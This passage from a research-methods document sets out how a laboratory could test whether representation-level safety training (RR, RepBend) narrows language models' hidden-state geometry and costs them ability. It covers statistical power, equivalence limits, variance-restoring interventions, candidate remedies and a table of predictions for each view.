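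The same issue affects any claim that geometry predicts damage. The 55 models from one starting point come from only eleven conditions, and a correlation across eleven averages has to exceed 0.60 to be significant. A stronger test is whether, among runs of the same recipe, those with the narrowest hidden states also lose the most ability.

With dozens of outcomes, some will cross the 5% significance threshold by chance, so the laboratory should name a few main outcomes in advance, such as long-form mathematics, correct answers to boundary prompts and learning from 300 examples.

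### Showing that nothing changed

The view that the change stays confined predicts no difference, but failing to find a difference is only weak evidence for that view. The laboratory has to set a limit beforehand on how large a loss counts as negligible, then show that the true loss is below it. With a limit of two points and a standard error of 0.65, an observed loss of up to 0.9 points would pass the usual test. With the unpaired standard error of 1.7, even identical scores would not show that the true loss is under two points.

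Kaplan adds two checks. One compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. The other damages the model by a known amount to find out what the tests can detect. For the second check, the laboratory could delete 10, 100 and 1,000 low-variance directions from the original model's hidden states at layer 20. If the tests missed even the largest deletion, their failure to detect damage from RR would be weak evidence that RR did none. The released RepBend version of Llama-3 is another useful check, because good tests should easily detect its fault.

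### Changing the geometry on purpose

Even if the models with the narrowest hidden states also lose the most ability, something else could cause both, such as how far training moved the hidden states in total. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) makes the general point that cosine similarity measures geometry, not computation, and that a causal claim needs an intervention.

One intervention is to train each model again with a penalty that keeps harmless hidden states spread out. Let $v_i$ be directions in which the original model's hidden states vary on harmless text, with variances $\lambda_i$. The added term could be

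$$\beta\sum_i\text{ReLU}\Big(1-\frac{\text{Var}(v_i\cdot h')}{\lambda_i}\Big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the variance along every $v_i$ is at least as large as before. Unlike a stronger retain term, it allows the hidden states to move. The $v_i$ should include many low-variance directions, since Li and colleagues found that models rely on them. Effective rank would be hard to use as a penalty because a batch of 16 texts is too small to estimate it reliably. The variance along one fixed direction is a single number that the laboratory can average over many batches.

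*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* has already changed rank this way, by adding a term that rewarded high stable rank and a penalty that kept directions apart. Together they raised a normalised measure of rank from 0.17 with ordinary fine-tuning to between 0.33 and 0.40. The result barely changed when the strength of the stable-rank term varied by a factor of 100.

If the penalty used extra texts, those texts alone might restore ability. A control run should therefore use the same texts with a penalty that only keeps their average hidden state in place. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) has a similar matched comparison for reinforcement learning. It compares one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained only through channels that contribute little to anisotropy with another trained in full, each using 64,000 sampled answers.

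The second intervention needs no retraining. If the variance along a direction $u$ has grown from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$, the laboratory can shrink it back while the model runs:

$$h'\;\to\;h'+\Big(\sqrt{\lambda/\lambda'}-1\Big)\big(u\cdot(h'-\mu')\big)\,u$$

where $\mu'$ is the average new hidden state. Deleting the direction would also destroy whatever information lies along it, whereas this rescaling keeps it.

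The experiment needs a control that makes a change of the same size in a random direction, to measure the effect of disturbing the model in any way. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied hidden states from one run of a model into another to rescue failed answers. Replacing the copied states with random vectors of the same length lowered the success rate to 20.7%, so about a fifth of the effect came from the disturbance alone.

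After either intervention, the laboratory has to measure safety again, because restoring the old geometry might simply undo the safety training, in which case ability should return anyway. The laboratory could also run the test in reverse by giving the original model's hidden states the changes in variance seen after safety training, stretching the directions that gained variance and shrinking those that lost it. If these changes cause the damage, the original model should then fail on the same kinds of question.

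### Remedies to test alongside

Developers have proposed several remedies, with little evidence for any of them. The KL term has the most encouraging result, because the variant of RepBend that gave it more weight kept nearly all of its GSM8K score. But that variant also had a margin, and none of Simko and colleagues' runs removes only the KL term. They also added a KL term to RR, and that variant scored 74.8% on GSM8K, against 75.4% for RR itself. RR had not lowered the score, however, so there was no loss for the KL term to reverse. Testing RepBend in all four combinations, with and without a margin and with and without the KL term, would separate the two effects.

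Replay mixes general data into later training. Liu and colleagues try shares of 5%, 10% and 20% while holding the total number of tokens fixed. They also try a short general refresher after the safety stage, the penalty on squared cosines, and a penalty on updates that reuse old directions:

$$\eta\sum_\ell\lVert Q_\ell^\top Q_\ell^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $Q_\ell$ are the main output directions of the new update at layer $\ell$, and those of $Q_\ell^{\text{old}}$ come from earlier updates. Of these remedies, only the refresher has results in a table, and the other results appear only in charts. Rank and later learning both improved with the refresher, but the table has no refusal score for the refreshed model, so some of the safety training may have been lost.

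Each remedy could also work for a reason unrelated to geometry. Replay changes what the model learns. Decorrelated updates might give the adapter more usable capacity, so Liu and colleagues compare them with a larger adapter. They count a remedy as successful only if it reduces collapse and keeps most of the gain from the training it accompanies. For safety training, the laboratory should also require an equal level of safety and test the frozen probes.

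### What each view predicts

The laboratory should write down the predictions before it trains anything, because otherwise each view could fit almost any result. "Control" in the table means the model given next-token training on the retain set.

| Measurement | The change stays confined | The change has a hidden cost | Geometry says little about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among harmless prompts | Falls no further than in the control | Falls further, most of all near the harmful set | May fall, without predicting lost ability |
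| Long answers in maths, code and tool use | Loss smaller than the limit set in advance | Loss grows with length | Any loss is unrelated to rank or anisotropy |
| Success with 256 tries | Same as the control | Falls even if single-try scores hold | Unrelated to rank |
| Boundary prompts from unseen collections | Little extra refusal or breakdown | More of both, the closer the prompt is to harmful ones | Any rise is unrelated to lost variance |
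| New task near the harmful set, few examples | Learns as fast as the control | Learns more slowly | Learns as fast once the learning rate is tuned |
| Frozen probes on harmless prompts | False alarms stay near their old rate | False alarms change | False alarms may change |
| Refitted probes for fine distinctions | As accurate as before | Less accurate, especially near the harmful set | As accurate as before |
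| Restoring the lost variance at equal safety | Little to restore | Ability returns, beyond the random control | Variance returns but ability doesn't |
| Giving the original model the same changes in variance | No prediction | Causes similar failures | Causes few failures once later layers adapt |
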